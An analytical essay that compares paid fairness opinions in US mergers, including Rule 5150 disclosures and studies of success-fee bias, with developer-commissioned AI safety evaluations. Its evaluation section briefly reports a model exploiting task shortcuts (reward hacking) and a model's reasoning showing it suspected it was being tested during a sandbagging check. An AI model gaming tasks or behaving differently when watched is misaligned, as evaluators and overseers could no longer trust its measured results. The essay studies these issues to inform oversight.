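# What disclosure rules for paid fairness opinions suggest for AI developers' commissioned safety evaluations

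## What fairness opinions and commissioned AI evaluations are

A fairness opinion is a letter in which a financial adviser, usually an investment bank, tells a company's board that the price in a deal is fair, from a financial point of view, to a particular group of shareholders. Boards usually ask for one when they are selling the company or merging it with another. The company pays for the letter, and the bank often earns a much larger success fee if the deal closes. US law and self-regulation deal with this conflict of interest mostly by making the bank disclose it.

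Developers, the companies that build AI models, now also seek outside opinions. They invite evaluators, organisations with expertise in assessing AI systems, to test a model, probe its safeguards or check the company's claims about its risks. A commissioned evaluation is work that an evaluator does at a developer's invitation and on terms the two have agreed, with or without pay. Governments, customers and investors may then treat the result as evidence about the model's safety. Banks disclose their ties to the parties in a deal. Whether evaluators should have to disclose their ties to developers depends partly on how similar the two kinds of work are.

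### How a board gets a fairness opinion

The board, or a committee of its independent directors, begins by hiring a bank. According to *Takeover Law and Practice* (2026), a guide by the New York law firm Wachtell Lipton, such a committee should choose its own advisers rather than leave the choice to management or a controlling shareholder. The bank is often already working on the deal. Martin and Schrum (2006), in *Elevating the Fairness Opinion above a Merger Ritual*, cite figures for 2004 deals worth more than $500 million. Where the financial adviser was known, only 7% of companies named an opinion provider other than their main adviser. The bank and the board then sign an engagement letter, which sets out the purpose of the opinion and the information the bank will use. The company commonly agrees in the letter to cover the bank against claims by outsiders, including shareholders. The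 bank usually makes clear that it has not checked the figures the company supplied.

By this stage the two companies have normally settled the main terms, so the bank is judging a price that already exists. It does so by estimating what the company is worth, generally in several ways:

- **Comparable companies.** The bank looks at how the stock market prices similar companies relative to their sales or earnings, and applies the same ratios to the company for sale.
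- **Past deals.** The bank looks at what buyers paid for similar companies, including how far they went above the market price.
- **Discounted cash flow.** The bank forecasts the cash that the business will generate and converts it into today's money, so that an amount C arriving in t years counts as C/(1+r)^t, where r is a discount rate that rises with risk.

Each method leaves a good deal to the bank's judgement. A business that yields a steady $100 million a year for ever is worth $1 billion at a discount rate of 10%, and $1.11 billion at 9%. Reasonable analysts can differ by a percentage point on the rate, and they can also disagree about the forecasts. In the law review article *Fairness Opinions*, Davidoff (2006) found that the banking industry had no uniform guidelines on which methods to use or how much weight to give each. The bank combines the results into a range of values, and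 it can call the deal price fair if the price falls inside that range. Martin and Schrum remark that it usually does.

The bankers first present their work to a fairness committee of senior colleagues, who must approve the opinion. The committee may catch weak analysis, but its members work for the same bank. The bankers then give their opinion aloud at a board meeting and confirm it in a letter of two or three pages. Most of the letter is assumptions and qualifications, and the opinion itself is one sentence near the end. Directors also receive a "board book" with the underlying analyses. Davidoff thinks any value a fairness opinion has comes from that book, because it lets directors ask how the bankers arrived at their range.

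If the directors approve a deal that needs shareholder consent, the company sends its shareholders a proxy statement, which explains what they are voting on. Wachtell Lipton explains that staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, require the statement to summarize the bank's analyses and describe any limits the board placed on them. Rule 5150 of FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, also requires disclosures about the bank's own interests. Shareholders therefore read a letter that the bank addressed to the board. Davidoff says banks do this because they fear liability and want to be able to deny later that shareholders relied on the opinion, even though it is about fairness to those same shareholders.

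A shareholder could easily read too much into the letter. It gives no single figure for what the company is worth and no advice on how to vote. In its 2005 letter to AT&T's board, for instance, Credit Suisse First Boston expressly declined to recommend a vote to any shareholder. The bank also doesn't promise that the price is the best available. A price near the bottom of the range still counts as fair, and another buyer might pay more. The word "fair" has no settled meaning either, and could refer to the price an open auction would produce, the price two independent parties would reach by bargaining, or the price the company would fetch in liquidation. Banks rarely specify which they mean.

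### Smith v. Van Gorkom and the demand for opinions

The law seldom requires a board to obtain a fairness opinion. Boards began routinely obtaining them largely because of the Delaware Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Smith v. Van Gorkom*. Delaware's courts matter far beyond the state because more than half of US public companies are incorporated there.

The case concerned Trans Union, which earned most of its money by leasing railcars. In September 1980 its chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, suggested a price of $55 a share to the investor Jay Pritzker, when the shares were trading at around $38. He based the price on a rough estimate of what a buyer could borrow and then repay from Trans Union's own cash flow, not on a valuation of the company. He called a board meeting at a day's notice and did not tell most of the directors what it was for. He did not invite Salomon Brothers, the company's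 investment bank. The directors heard him speak for twenty minutes and saw no documents on the terms or the price. The chief financial officer told them that $55 was within the range of a fair price but "at the beginning of the range". Nobody asked to see his studies, which he had not designed as a valuation. The directors approved the sale in about two hours, and Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening without reading it.

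The court found the directors grossly negligent and held them liable to the shareholders. A large premium over the market price did not help them, because they themselves believed that the market undervalued the shares. Holders of 69.9% of the shares had voted in favour, but their approval could not excuse the board's mistake because the board had not told them all the material facts. Van Gorkom had asked his directors only whether $55 was a fair price that shareholders should have the chance to accept, not whether it was the highest price they could get. A fairness opinion addresses the same narrow question.

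The Delaware Supreme Court added that it was not requiring fairness opinions, and that company insiders are often better placed than outsiders to value a business. Boards and their lawyers took a more cautious view. Cleveland, in *An Economic and Behavioral Analysis of Investment Bankers When Delivering Fairness Opinions* (2006), interprets the decision as suggesting that a banker's letter would protect directors from claims that they had been careless, and demand for the letters rose. The size of the increase is less clear. Davidoff reports one study in which the share of target companies with an opinion rose from 19% in 1985 to 42% in 1986, but the same study gives 57% for 1980 to 1985 as a whole, which is hard to reconcile with such a low starting point. Later figures are more reliable. In a large sample of deals announced between 1994 and 2003, about 80% of targets had an opinion.

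Boards buy fairness opinions for legal protection as well as information. Delaware corporate law protects directors who rely in good faith on an expert they chose with reasonable care, and a bank's letter is a convenient way to show that reliance. But in a 2013 case about the sale of the payments company NetSpend, a Delaware judge counted the board's reliance on a "weak" fairness opinion among the reasons for finding the sale process unreasonable.

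### How a developer gets an AI evaluation

Developers that have a safety policy for their most capable models typically assess those models themselves. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are developers, describes the usual procedure. The developer's staff first test whether a new model has crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to give substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. If it has, they add safeguards and then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. An outside evaluator can add to this work at either stage, and the developer decides when to bring one in and how deep the evaluation should go.

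The two sides then agree on access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal whose authors include staff of several evaluators, reports that developers usually grant access to non-public information through custom contracts, and that the public rarely sees the terms. Depending on the job, the evaluator may get the model itself, advice on how to get the best performance from it, internal documents or interviews with staff. A few evaluators now have people embedded at the developer.

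Access can change what an evaluator concludes. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives an example. Apollo Research checked whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly on a test if it had reason to think that high scores might block its release. The model answered correctly, but Apollo could also read its reasoning traces, the records of its intermediate steps, and found clear signs in 52% of the samples that the model suspected it was being tested. Apollo would have had less reason for caution if it had seen only the answers.

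#### Testing a model

In one kind of commissioned evaluation, the evaluator runs the model on tasks to measure what it can do, or attacks its safeguards to see whether they hold. The evaluator sometimes repeats the developer's tests to see whether the results match, and sometimes uses its own methods, which gives a more independent check.

Like a valuation, a test result depends on choices that the expert makes. METR, another evaluator, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they would take a person. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from reward hacking, or exploiting shortcuts in the tasks, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Results also depend on how many tokens (the units of text that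 a model processes) the evaluator lets the model use. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, raised the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens in its tests of computer hacking ability, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million could have reported an accurate score that led readers to underestimate the model.

#### Reviewing the developer's argument

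An evaluator may also be asked to judge whether the developer's case for safety is sound, which the Frontier Model Forum calls a holistic review. The developer supplies a claim, for example that a model cannot meaningfully help anyone to build a biological weapon, together with its test results, its assumptions and the conditions under which the claim holds. The evaluator checks the reasoning for weak inferences and unstated assumptions, and may not run the model at all.

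Outsiders need to know which kind of work the evaluator did. A reviewer can find an argument sound while taking the developer's measurements on trust, as a bank does with a company's forecasts. A tester can measure one capability well without having a view on whether the developer should release the model. In its glossary, OpenAI defines an "evaluation" as a particular test and an "assessment" as a broader judgement that may also draw on documents and interviews. In common usage, "commissioned evaluation" covers both. It also covers work in which the evaluator is closer to a contractor than to a checker, supplying extra labour or specialist knowledge, for instance by designing a test in a field that the developer's staff do not know well.

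The developer sees the results first, and the agreement determines what anyone else sees. Brundage and colleagues report that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. Users, insurers, investors and policymakers then have to rely on evaluations without knowing the terms, and they often cannot tell from public material whether anyone softened or withheld a negative finding.

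### The structure they share

In both settings, the party that wants a favourable answer chooses the expert, and outsiders rely on the result. Boards generally hope to complete the sales they have negotiated, and developers to release the models they have spent heavily on. Each controls much of the information its expert sees. Neither kind of expert works to a fixed standard. Davidoff found no agreed definition of fairness, and the Frontier Model Forum says results are hard to compare because frontier model testing lacks technical standards.

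Brundage and colleagues take much of their inspiration from financial auditing, where independent auditors examine confidential records and publish conclusions for outsiders. AI evaluation might come to work that way, but current practice is arguably closer to the fairness opinion. Fairness opinions and AI evaluations are both judgements made on negotiated terms, often just before a big decision, and clients mostly obtain them by choice. This parallel is an inference from two literatures that have developed separately, and each point of it has to be tested.

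Writers on both fairness opinions and AI evaluations worry about conflicts of interest. A conflict of interest exists when someone whose judgement others rely on also has a stake that could distort that judgement, even if the judgement is sound. The term describes a risk, though people often hear it as an accusation. Before Van Gorkom approached Pritzker, his managers had raised the idea of buying Trans Union themselves. He vetoed it because of the potential conflict, since as buyers they would have wanted a low price, while their duty to the shareholders called for a high one. Wachtell Lipton notes that a potential conflict does not in itself disqualify a bank, but the board has to find out about it, monitor it and manage it. By the same reasoning, an evaluator that needs a developer's goodwill to get access to the next model has a conflict of interest even if all its findings are correct.

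## How a success fee affects the adviser's opinion

An adviser's success fee can be many times its opinion fee. *How Do Multiple Regulators Regulate?* (Berger, Geoffroy and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the opinion fee was $1 million and the advice fee, due only if the deal closed, was about $43 million. Critics suspect that a bank in this position will call almost any price fair. Banks reply that they have internal controls to keep their valuations independent. The strength of the temptation depends on the size of the fees and on how much a bad opinion might hurt the bank later. Researchers have looked for signs of its influence in the valuations that companies publish.

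### What a bank loses by saying no

The bank's pay can be written as

Pay = F + S × 1[deal closes]

where F is the opinion fee and S is the success fee. The last term equals 1 if the deal closes and 0 if it does not. Nothing in the formula depends directly on what the opinion says, so on paper the bank is free to call the price unfair. But directors and shareholders are less likely to approve a deal that their own bank has criticized, and the opinion therefore affects the bank's pay through the chance of closing.

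Suppose, with invented numbers, that F is $1 million, S is $19 million, and an adverse opinion would cut the chance of closing from 90% to 10%.

| Opinion | Chance of closing | Opinion fee | Expected success fee | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 90% | $1.0 million | $17.1 million | $18.1 million |
| Not fair | 10% | $1.0 million | $1.9 million | $2.9 million |

Saying no costs the bank an expected $15.2 million, which is the $19 million success fee multiplied by the 0.8 fall in the chance of closing. The opinion fee doesn't affect this figure because the bank receives it either way. With the same probabilities, the bank in Berger and colleagues' example would expect to lose about $34 million. They add that under some contracts the bank receives its opinion fee only if it finds the deal fair. In the invented example, that would raise the expected cost of saying no to $16.2 million.

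The 80-point fall is the least certain of these assumptions. If the parties would probably go ahead anyway, or would agree on a better price, the bank has less to lose. With a fall of only 10 points, the expected loss would be $1.9 million.

A bank that approves a price it believes to be unfair also risks lawsuits and the loss of clients who no longer trust its work. The expected cost of these risks has to be at least $15.2 million to offset the fee in the example. Exposure would therefore have to cost the bank at least $304 million if the bankers see a 5% chance that anyone will expose the bad opinion, or $76 million if they see a 20% chance.

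Liability may not cause losses that large, because the client has usually agreed to cover the bank against claims by outsiders, so much depends on reputation. Liu (2015), in *Essays on Mergers and Acquisitions*, sets out the argument that banks profit from a reputation for independent, careful work and so have a reason not to approve deals automatically. But boards and managers choose the bank, and some may prefer one that rarely causes trouble. Liu also describes the view of the legal scholar Daniel Fischel, who wrote soon after *Van Gorkom* that companies would easily find an expert to call a price fair if it was well above the market price. If Fischel was right, a bank that refuses loses its fee and the deal goes ahead with another expert's opinion.

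Tuch (2023), in *Fairness Opinions and SPAC Reform*, found that advisers less concerned about their reputations generally wrote the fairness opinions for special purpose acquisition companies (SPACs), which raise money on the stock market to merge with a private business. Those opinions did not address the position of the public shareholders, and they relied on assumptions that often led to implausible valuations. This fits the idea that reputation restrains banks, although boards that wanted a lenient opinion may have sought out such advisers.

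Bankers seldom have to choose between refusing to give an opinion and giving a false one, because the range of values they call fair is wide. *In Defense of Fairness Opinions* (2017) reviews ten years of public filings. It also appeared under the name of Kroll, a firm that sells such opinions. For deals of $10 billion or more, the discounted cash flow ranges ran on average from 78% to 106% of the offer price. On a $10 billion offer, that is $7.8 billion to $10.6 billion, so an offer 20% lower would still have fallen inside the range. The review nevertheless presents such ranges as narrow enough to be useful to a board. A success fee probably matters most when the price is near the edge of the range, where a slightly different forecast or discount rate would change the opinion.

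Bankers can also lean towards a deal without thinking about money. Berger and colleagues point out that an adviser who has spent months putting a deal together is likely to feel it is fair.

### Why clients agree to success fees

Companies have good reasons to pay their advisers this way. A board cannot easily tell how hard a bank is working to find buyers or keep negotiations going, so a success fee rewards the bank for the result. It also spares the company a large bill if the deal fails. In the example, the company owes $1 million in fees if the sale fails, whereas a flat fee with the same expected cost would be $18.1 million whether or not the sale closed. A bank that expects to complete good deals may also be more willing than a weaker rival to accept a success fee.

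A success fee can also give the bank a reason to seek a higher price. Suppose S is 1% of the price, so a $19 million fee corresponds to a $1.9 billion sale. If the bank persuades the buyer to pay 1% more, the shareholders receive another $19 million and the bank another $190,000. But if the bank pushes too hard and the buyer leaves, it loses the whole $19 million and keeps only $1 million of the $20 million it would have earned.

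The shareholders would often want the bank to take more risk than this. Suppose the company is worth $1.52 billion on its own. The shareholders then gain $380 million from a sale at $1.9 billion and $399 million at the higher price. If the deal starts with a 90% chance of closing, asking for more money benefits them on average as long as that chance stays above about 85.7%. It benefits the bank only if the chance stays above about 89.1%. A demand that lowered the chance to 88% would therefore help the shareholders on average but reduce the bank's expected fee.

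The board could narrow this gap by paying a higher percentage on the last part of the price. If the bank received 5% of every dollar above $1.9 billion, an extra 1% on the price would bring it $950,000, and in this example it would then accept the same risk as the shareholders. But a steeper fee only improves the bank's bargaining over deals that are worth doing. Suppose instead that the company is worth $2 billion. Selling it for $1.9 billion costs the shareholders $100 million, yet the bank still earns $19 million if the sale closes. A fairness opinion is supposed to protect shareholders from such a sale, but the bank earns nothing for protecting them if its fee is due only on closing.

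For a buyer's adviser, a percentage fee is worse still. The buyer wants to pay less, while the bank's fee grows with the price.

### Valuations by sellers' advisers

Researchers can study the valuations behind a bank's opinion, but not what the bank privately thinks of the price. A seller's bank that wants to justify an offer has to keep its estimate of the company's worth low enough for the offer to look fair.

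In *Truth and Bias in M&A Target Fairness Valuations*, Shaffer (2019) tested for bias in the discounted cash flow valuations of US public companies for sale between 2006 and 2016. The true value of a company is unknown, so Shaffer concentrated on discount rates, for which financial theory and industry convention give fairly clear guidance. Shaffer could then estimate a normal rate for each company and see when banks departed from it. A bank that worked backwards from a low price would choose a high rate, because a higher rate lowers the valuation.

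Banks tended to use higher discount rates when the premium, the amount by which the deal price exceeds the earlier market price, was lower. When the premium was 5 percentage points lower, the discount rate was on average 0.1 percentage points higher. In a typical valuation, that increase lowers the result by the equivalent of about 1.5 points of premium, so the banks had moved their valuations about 30% of the way towards the price. Shaffer found that the bias had shrunk in later years, especially among investment banks, and thinks the likely reason was a Delaware court's criticism of after-the-fact valuations.

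Shaffer also found that the valuations were informative. A small group of deals collapsed unexpectedly, usually because of regulators, so the companies stayed on the stock market and their later returns could be measured. Those with higher fairness valuations did better in the medium and long term, even after Shaffer allowed for the premium their shareholders had missed. For completed deals, Shaffer estimated the target's value to the buyer from the buyer's later performance, and the valuations helped predict that value too. The version published in *Management Science*, *Are Third-Party Fundamental Valuations Relevant in Public Company Takeovers?* (2023), also reports that the valuations contain information missing from the earlier share price.

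Banks also adjust their valuations when a client is more likely to face a lawsuit. *Litigation Risk and Strategic M&A Valuation* (Yost, 2024) describes research by Yost and three co-authors on mergers completed between 2000 and 2015. In 2007, a court ruling and a change to Delaware law gave shareholders more reason to seek appraisal, in which a judge decides what their shares are worth instead of the merger price applying. The researchers compared fairness opinions for Delaware companies before and after 2007, using companies incorporated elsewhere as a control group.

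They measured whether a bank had picked cheap companies for its comparison, judging its choice against all the peer groups it could have picked from the same industry. They also measured the ratio of the discounted cash flow value to the merger price. Relative to companies elsewhere, the peer measure for Delaware companies fell by 16.2% of its average and the cash flow ratio by 5.2%. Both measures had followed similar trends in the two groups before 2008. When court rulings in late 2015 and early 2016 sharply reduced merger litigation in Delaware, the valuations returned to about their earlier levels.

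The reversal makes chance and unrelated trends unlikely explanations for the change. The effect was also stronger in management buyouts, where the managers are on the buying side and want a low price, and in deals that the chief executive negotiated without a special committee of independent directors. Low valuations also seem to have given some protection against appraisal petitions, which rose by 7.0% among Delaware companies whose banks had chosen low-valued peers, compared with 11.4% among those whose banks had chosen high-valued ones. Shareholders may have paid for this protection, since premiums rose for Delaware companies as a whole but fell slightly where the bank had used low-valued peers. This is good evidence that banks fit their valuations to a client's needs. It is weaker evidence about success fees, because the fear of a lawsuit and the wish to close the deal both encourage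 a bank to value the company low.

Earlier work was more favourable to sellers' banks. Cain's *The information content of fairness opinions in negotiated mergers* examined valuations from 1998 to 2005 and concluded that sellers' advisers valued the companies correctly on average. Those valuations predate the legal changes of 2007. An average can also hide the kind of bias that Shaffer measured, because the errors may cancel out if banks set their valuations too low when the price is poor and too high when it is generous.

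*Do Fairness Opinion Valuations Contain Useful Information?* (Cain and Denis, 2010), a later study of the same period, found that share prices reacted when companies made the opinions public. The reaction was more positive when the bank's valuation was high relative to the offer, so investors apparently learned something from the valuation. The most prestigious banks produced more accurate valuations than lower-ranked ones.

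### Whether the opinion helps the seller's shareholders

A biased valuation might still help shareholders if it led to better deals. Kisgen, Qian and Song (2009), in *Are fairness opinions fair?*, compared deals with and without opinions between 1994 and 2003 and found that seller-side opinions made no difference to the outcome. Makhija and Narayanan (2007), in *Fairness Opinions in Mergers and Acquisitions*, concluded that shareholders of both buyers and sellers mark down deals with opinions because they know about the conflict of interest, though they do so less when the adviser has a strong reputation.

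Both results depend on a comparison with sellers that had no opinion, and there may be very few of those. The 80% share for 1994 to 2003 comes from Kisgen and colleagues, but Liu collected the information by hand from merger documents for 1996 to 2011 and found 98.5%. Makhija and Narayanan relied mainly on a commercial database that misses many opinions, so they probably counted some deals as having no opinion when there was one. If the missing entries were random, they would tend to hide a difference between the two groups rather than create one. But sellers that truly had no opinion are so rare that they are probably unusual in other ways.

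Liu therefore looked instead at sellers that obtained more than one opinion. Their share rose from 7% early in the period to 25% later. They were more likely to be large, to face a hostile bid, or to have managers who were trying to buy the company. After adjusting for these differences, Liu estimated that a second opinion raised shareholders' returns by 31% over about forty trading days. An effect that large from one more letter is hard to believe, and some of it may reflect differences that the adjustment missed.

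Results from other countries suggest that the legal setting matters. Lobe and Schenk's *Fairness Opinions and Capital Markets* examines opinions for target companies in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, where the legal requirements differ considerably. Investors did not treat the opinions as important in Germany or Austria, but in Switzerland they created value for shareholders.

### Valuations by buyers' advisers

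A buyer's bank has the opposite incentive, to value the target too high. Its client's shareholders will worry about paying too much, and a high valuation makes the price look like a bargain. Consistent with this, Cain found that buyers' banks valued the target significantly above the offer price on average, while sellers' banks did not. Cain and Denis also report that buyers' banks were more optimistic.

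Buyers' opinions are also associated with poor stock market reactions. Kisgen and colleagues found that 37% of buyers obtained one. Those buyers paid lower premiums, and lower still if several advisers had given opinions. Yet their returns when the deal was announced were 2.3% lower than those of buyers without an opinion, especially if the premium was high. Kisgen and colleagues take this as a sign that investors are sceptical of such deals. Chen and Sami (2010), in *Does the Use of Fairness Opinions Impair the Acquirers' Abnormal Returns?*, found a similar shortfall, which was larger in industries where lawsuits are common. They interpret this as evidence about litigation risk. On that view, a board buys an opinion to protect itself when it is about to do a questionable deal.

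At least part of this has a simpler explanation. Buyers choose whether to get an opinion, and they may be more likely to want one when a deal is complicated or hard to value. Investors might dislike those deals even without an opinion.

Liu tried to get around this problem with a US stock exchange rule. A buyer must ask its own shareholders for approval if it pays for a merger by issuing new shares equal to 20% or more of those it already has. Liu estimated that a buyer's likelihood of obtaining a fairness opinion jumps by around 64% at the 20% line, where it starts to need this vote. Companies just above and just below the line should otherwise be much alike, so a difference in how their deals turn out might be due to the opinion.

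An ordinary comparison of 2,768 deals gave the familiar result that buyers with opinions had lower returns. Around the 20% line the result reversed, and opinions were associated with higher returns for the buyer and an additional gain of 6% to 7% in the combined value of the two companies. For a median-sized pair, worth $2.9 billion together, that is at least $174 million. Liu found no similar jump at false thresholds of 15% and 25%, and no sign that companies adjusted their share issues to stay on one side of the 20% line.

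This is a better test than a plain comparison, but crossing the threshold brings a shareholder vote as well as an opinion. Managers who have to win a vote may negotiate harder or avoid bad deals, and Liu's method cannot easily separate that effect from the effect of the opinion. The study gives good reason to doubt that opinions harm buyers, but weaker reason to believe that they help.

### Whether success fees explain the bias

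The studies that checked did not find that banks produce worse valuations when more of their pay depends on the deal closing, as we would expect if success fees were the main cause of bias. Cain found that the optimism of buyers' banks was unrelated to how much of their fee depended on closing, or to their earlier relationships with either company. Cain and Denis found that the share of the fee that depended on closing was also unrelated to the accuracy of valuations. Makhija and Narayanan, who were otherwise critical of fairness opinions, found no effect of contingent fees on how shareholders reacted.

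These findings count against the critics' simplest argument, that a bigger success fee leads to a more generous opinion. But they don't rule out bias from success fees. Companies don't assign fee structures at random. If stronger banks accept more of their pay as success fees and also do more accurate work, their skill could mask the effect of the incentive. A bank with $10 million at stake may also behave much like one with $20 million at stake, since either sum is far larger than the opinion fee. Berger and colleagues cite an average of $500,000 to $750,000 per opinion in the 2000s.

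A bank paid a fixed fee also has reasons to please the client. It may hope for work on the next deal, or for other business from the same managers. If most banks share that hope, comparing banks with and without success fees would show little difference even though both groups were biased. The evidence that banks shift their valuations towards what the client needs is stronger than the evidence that success fees cause the shift.

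Independence seems to matter in some deals. According to Berger and colleagues, Kisgen and colleagues found that the independence of a buyer's opinion writer affected both the premium and the probability that the deal closed. A bank without a success fee is more independent in one respect, but it can still have other ties to the client.

### Objections that never reach the record

Almost all published fairness opinions are favourable, but this would be true even if every bank were honest. Suppose that 100 boards consult honest banks about a price and the banks object in 20 cases. Those boards negotiate a better price or drop the deal. If all 20 drop it, the public sees 80 letters, all favourable. If the banks had approved every price, the public would have seen 100 letters, also all favourable.

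Bankers have plenty of time to object to a price in private before they write a fairness opinion. Liu recounts that when the oil services company Baker Hughes bought its rival BJ Services, it hired Goldman Sachs in August 2008. The bank presented a preliminary analysis in July 2009 and gave its formal opinion at the end of August, just before the companies announced the deal. A deal lawyer argues in The Middle Market's *Regarding Fairness Opinions, Pros Ask What's Fair* that unfair deals tend to be abandoned before the letter stage. That may well be true, but people who work on deals have an interest in believing it, and outsiders have no list of abandoned deals to check it against.

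Adverse opinions become public when a board wants to resist a bid. In June 2007 the Swiss drug company Roche offered $75 a share for Ventana Medical Systems, an American diagnostics company. Goldman Sachs and Merrill Lynch told Ventana's board that the offer was inadequate, and the board recommended that shareholders reject it. In January 2008 both banks found a revised offer of $89.50 fair. The increase was worth about $490 million on the roughly 34 million shares outstanding at the time of the first offer. The case shows that banks are willing to criticize a price in public, but here the criticism supported their client's decision, so we can't infer from it how often a bank opposes a board that wants to sell.

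The effects of unfavourable reports are easier to study in Australia, where there are more of them. *The Role of Independent Expert Reports in Australian M&A Market* covers 2,888 deals between 1991 and 2013. When an expert called an offer "neither fair nor reasonable", the buyer raised the premium by 5%, other things being equal, although companies in a weak bargaining position gained less. A favourable report made a deal more likely to succeed, but an unfavourable one had no effect on its chances. If the same held in the United States, the 80-point fall in the invented example would be much too large, and banks would risk less by objecting than their critics assume. The two settings may differ too much to support that conclusion, since Australian experts may not have the same pay and duties as an American bank waiting for a success fee.

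All the American studies are limited because they include no deals to which a bank objected. Yost and the three co-authors used only completed mergers. Shaffer could follow some deals that collapsed, but banks had given those a favourable opinion before regulators or other events stopped them. These data can show that banks adjust their figures on the deals they approve. To find out how often a success fee keeps a bank from objecting at all, researchers would need to see the advice given to boards while the boards could still change the price or walk away.

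## What deal advisers must disclose, and where success fees are barred

Regulators wrote their rules without knowing how often a success fee keeps a bank from objecting to a deal. US regulators allowed the fee but required banks to disclose it to shareholders. Australia's regulator does not accept an expert as independent if the expert's fee depends on the deal's outcome, and a Canadian court has refused to rely on an opinion paid for with a success fee.

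### What Rule 5150 requires

Rule 5150 applies to FINRA's members, which are US securities firms, including investment banks. It covers an opinion that a bank gives to a company's board if the bank knows, or has reason to know, that the company's public shareholders will receive the opinion or a description of it. FINRA's guide to the rule, *SEC Approves New NASD Rule 2290 Regarding Fairness Opinions* (2007), explains that a deal requiring a shareholder vote gives the bank reason to know. Opinions for a special committee of the board are also covered. The rule requires no disclosure if only the board will see the opinion and shareholders will not receive a description of it.

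FINRA's *5150. Fairness Opinions* lists six disclosures that the bank must make in the opinion itself. The bank must first disclose whether it has advised any party to the deal, and whether any of its pay for the advice or the opinion is a success fee, which depends on the deal closing. It must also disclose significant pay that depends on the closing but comes from connected transactions, such as a "stapled financing", in which the seller's bank offers to lend the buyer money for the purchase.

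The bank does not have to disclose the size of its fees. In the previous section's invented example, the bank stood to earn $19 million if the deal closed. It could comply by writing that it will receive a fee, part of which depends on the deal closing. A bank with a success fee of $190,000 could use the same sentence. Shareholders would know that the bank had something to lose by objecting, but they could not estimate how much.

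A bank must also disclose any other significant payment that depends on the deal closing, so that it can't avoid disclosure by calling its success fee something else. Small trading fees do not count as significant, but FINRA set no dollar or percentage threshold because it feared that any figure would become the de facto standard. Instead, a payment is significant if a reasonable reader would want to know about it when judging whether the bank has a conflict of interest.

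The bank must also disclose each material relationship it has had with any party to the deal in the past two years, and any future one that is "mutually understood to be contemplated". A bank that advises the seller therefore has to mention paid work it did for the buyer last year, though again not how much it was paid. This addresses only part of the problem of repeat business, because a bank that merely hopes the buyer will hire it later has no mutual understanding to disclose. FINRA also told its members that the rule never requires them to break a duty of confidentiality, so some of the relationships that clients most want to keep quiet may go undisclosed.

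The bank must also say whether it independently verified any of the company information that formed a substantial basis for the opinion, and describe what it verified. If it verified nothing, one sentence saying so is enough. It must say whether a fairness committee approved the opinion, and whether the opinion covers the fairness of what directors, officers and employees will receive compared with what public shareholders will receive. The bank can meet this last requirement by stating that it has no view on insiders' pay.

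The second half of the rule requires each bank to have a written internal process for approving opinions. The process must set out when the bank will use a fairness committee, how it chooses the members and what qualifications they need. The bank can decide that some deals don't need a committee, but when it uses one, people from outside the deal team must take part in the review and approval. Members of the deal team may also sit on the committee. The bank also needs a process for deciding whether its valuation methods are appropriate. It does not have to publish any of these procedures.

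Rule 5150 therefore does not remove the conflict. The bank that Berger and colleagues describe had about $43 million depending on the deal, and it could still write the opinion as long as it disclosed that its fee was contingent.

### Why the rule has no ban and no amounts

The rule originated with the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which became FINRA in 2007. In November 2004, the association used *Fairness Opinions Issued by Members* to ask for comments on a possible rule. It said that a bank might find a deal fair if management supported it and unfair if management opposed it. It added that the pressure to agree with management could be especially strong when the bank had helped design the deal or would earn a fee on completion. Langton (2004), in *NASD seeks comment on proposed fairness opinion rule*, quotes the association's chairman, Robert Glauber, as saying that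 investors might judge an opinion differently if they knew about such a fee.

CCBJ's *Investment Bank Fairness Opinions* reported speculation that NASD would go further and require a separate firm to write the opinion. Some banks had already begun refusing to give opinions when they had a conflict, and others advised clients to get a second, independent opinion. But NASD would have had to impose the requirement on its own members, and Jim Dawson, a securities lawyer, told CFO that he would be "shocked" if it did. Marjorie Bowen, who ran the fairness opinion business at the investment bank Houlihan Lokey, said an independence rule would be "great" for her firm. Houlihan claimed to have no other interest in the deal for as many as 95% of its opinions.

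Of the twenty letters NASD received, twelve supported a rule, seven opposed it and one took no position. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations* (2006), the notice that published the proposal, describes what the commenters wanted. CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, asked NASD to forbid success fees for any bank that wrote an opinion on the same deal. The AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, wanted the ban to cover only the fee for the opinion. Kane & Company wanted to disqualify firms that did more than a certain amount of securities business with the company, but the AFL-CIO did not think a business relationship was enough to disqualify a bank.

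NASD accepted that the arguments for independent opinions, or for opinions without success fees, "may be well-founded", but it rejected a ban. No statute or regulation requires a fairness opinion, and a board that wants an independent adviser or a flat fee can ask for one, so NASD thought such choices belonged to boards and to state corporate law. It also noted that those who wanted stronger measures disagreed with one another.

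These reasons are not very convincing. Leaving the choice to the board works if the board wants a critical opinion, but NASD's initial worry was that banks give management the answer it prefers. The disagreement was also smaller than NASD suggested. The ban CalPERS wanted would have covered opinion fees that depended on closing, so CalPERS and the AFL-CIO both opposed at least that arrangement. NASD's better argument was that, as a regulator of securities firms, it could not settle how directors should choose their advisers.

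NASD gave less explanation for leaving out fee amounts. Standard & Poor's, which had a valuation business, wanted banks to disclose the opinion fee. It argued that boards were less willing to pay for an independent opinion when their main adviser included an opinion in a larger package. NASD answered that a board could ask its bank for the price. That would inform the directors but not the shareholders.

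The SEC then asked the public whether banks should have to disclose the amounts of their success fees and their pay from other relationships. Two of the eight commenters in this second round favoured requiring this, according to NASD's *Form 19b-4* (2007), the association's reply to the comments. NASD still thought it was enough for investors to know that the fees and relationships existed. The SEC agreed in its approval order (SEC, 2007), reasoning that a description was enough to alert shareholders that the bank would gain from the deal and might have a conflict.

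That is a modest aim. Most opinions on large deals come from the company's main adviser, so the same disclosure could appear in most letters, and it does little to help a shareholder tell a slight conflict from a severe one. Disclosing the amounts would at least let shareholders compare the opinion fee with the success fee.

NASD also relaxed several other parts of its proposal after the second round of comments.

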